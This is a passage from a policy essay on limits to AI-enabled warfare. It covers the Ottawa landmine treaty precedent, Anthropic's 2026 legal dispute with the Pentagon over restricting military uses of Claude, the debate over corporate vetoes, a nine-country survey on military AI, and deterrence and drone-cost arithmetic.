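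A majority could try another route. Stop Killer Robots (2026) describes a procedure by which 65 or more member states can call a negotiating conference open to every country. Opponents of landmines also left the consensus forum, and they secured the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants still fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, partly because of clearance work and the fact that far fewer armies used mines. The number later rose again, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. A ban like this can save many lives in ordinary times, but it is weakest when governments feel threatened.

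### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A machine's maker can also refuse to supply its model for certain purposes. The main test of this so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude to kill autonomously in war or to spy on Americans en masse. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. The administration then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's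 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the administration also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The courts have disagreed over this. In late August the California court ruled for Anthropic and called the government's record "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic asked the full court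 on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The judges' questions at a hearing in May help explain the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports Judge Gregory Katsas's worry that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no sign of malice by the company.

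The refusal did little to restrain killing. The Pentagon recruited other suppliers, much as the officers at Józefów found other men to do the shooting. The penalty may also discourage the next company from refusing. Anthropic has argued that the appeals ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). One firm's refusal can matter only if its model is much better than the alternatives or if its competitors also refuse.

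### Whether companies should have a veto

Many people would not want the refusal to work. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier becomes essential to military operations and then reserves control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders cannot plan around that.

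This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company's judgement about war may be no better than a general's. An unexpected refusal could also get people killed, for example if a model stopped helping to defend a city because it misunderstood its task. That danger applies more to a model that refuses in the middle of an operation than to a contract that lists forbidden uses. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's two conditions in advance and could choose another supplier.

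But even in a democracy, soldiers don't have to obey every order from an elected leader. American soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, as the judge at Calley's trial told the jury. A model trained to the same standard would refuse to help massacre villagers and would otherwise obey. Anthropic went further by refusing some uses that the government considers lawful. A rule against helping with plainly criminal killing is therefore easier to defend on democratic grounds than a company's own list of forbidden uses.

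The hardest case is a government that is abandoning democracy. Its lawyers may declare an order to fire on protesters lawful, and a model that defers to them will not refuse it. But if the model answers to the company that made it, that company gains the power the government has lost, and Davidson and colleagues include leaders of AI companies among the likely plotters of a coup. A legislature could specify in law which orders the model must refuse, so that neither the president nor the company could remove those refusals alone. Independent testers would have to check that the deployed model still refused such orders. No country has disclosed doing this for its military AI.

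### Public opinion in nine countries

A legislature is more likely to write such a law if voters want it. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

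In every country, respondents gave the autonomous lethal system the least support. Support fell as the uses became more automated, and it was lower for lethal uses than for others. These results are encouraging for those who want a ban. But respondents did not reject military AI as a whole, and the best predictor of their support was whether they thought AI benefits society in general. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but they supported it somewhat more. The researchers suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their own country must have.

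People are therefore most uneasy about autonomous weapons and less uneasy about software that proposes targets for people to approve, which armies have used on a far larger scale in Gaza and Iran. The wording also matters, because the question about autonomous force described a "defense system" attacking "enemy units" and did not mention civilians. The survey left out Russia, Israel and Ukraine, and it measured attitudes rather than behavior. Public opinion can restrain a government that has to win elections and cannot hide its attacks, but it gives less protection to foreigners whom voters fear or seldom think about.

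### Deterrence and cost

A government with no conscience may still hold back because it fears retaliation. If it expects to gain B from an attack, and expects retaliation that does it harm R with probability p, it is better off not attacking when pR is greater than B. If the harm would be five times the gain, for example, the chance of retaliation must be above 20 per cent to make attacking a losing choice. This calculation does not depend on concern for the victims, so replacing soldiers with machines need not weaken deterrence. But machines may weaken it by making attacks harder to trace. A ballistic missile can be traced to its launch site, but a small drone made of commercial parts might not be, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous will estimate a much lower p.

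Deterrence also protects only those who can hit back or who have allies that will. In the Second World War, Germany produced thousands of tons of nerve agent but never used it in battle, probably in part because it feared the Allies would respond with gas. The same government gassed Jews and disabled people, who could not retaliate. When people cannot defend themselves against their own government, deterrence has to come from abroad, through intervention or the threat of trial, and foreign governments have often done nothing until it was too late.

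Cost restrains killing when each death is expensive. Militaries don't fire two-million-dollar cruise missiles at single ordinary soldiers, but small attack drones in Ukraine have cost around 500 dollars each. If one in five killed somebody, killing 100,000 people would take 500,000 drones and cost 250 million dollars, roughly the price of three F-35 fighter jets. An armed group would struggle to find that much money and that many warheads, and controls on explosives could make it harder. A state at war could easily afford it, since Ukraine alone built more than a million drones in 2024.

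Saving money can even increase the number of deaths. One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said the army preferred unguided bombs for low-ranking suspects because it did not want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. The unguided bombs could bring down a whole building on everyone inside.
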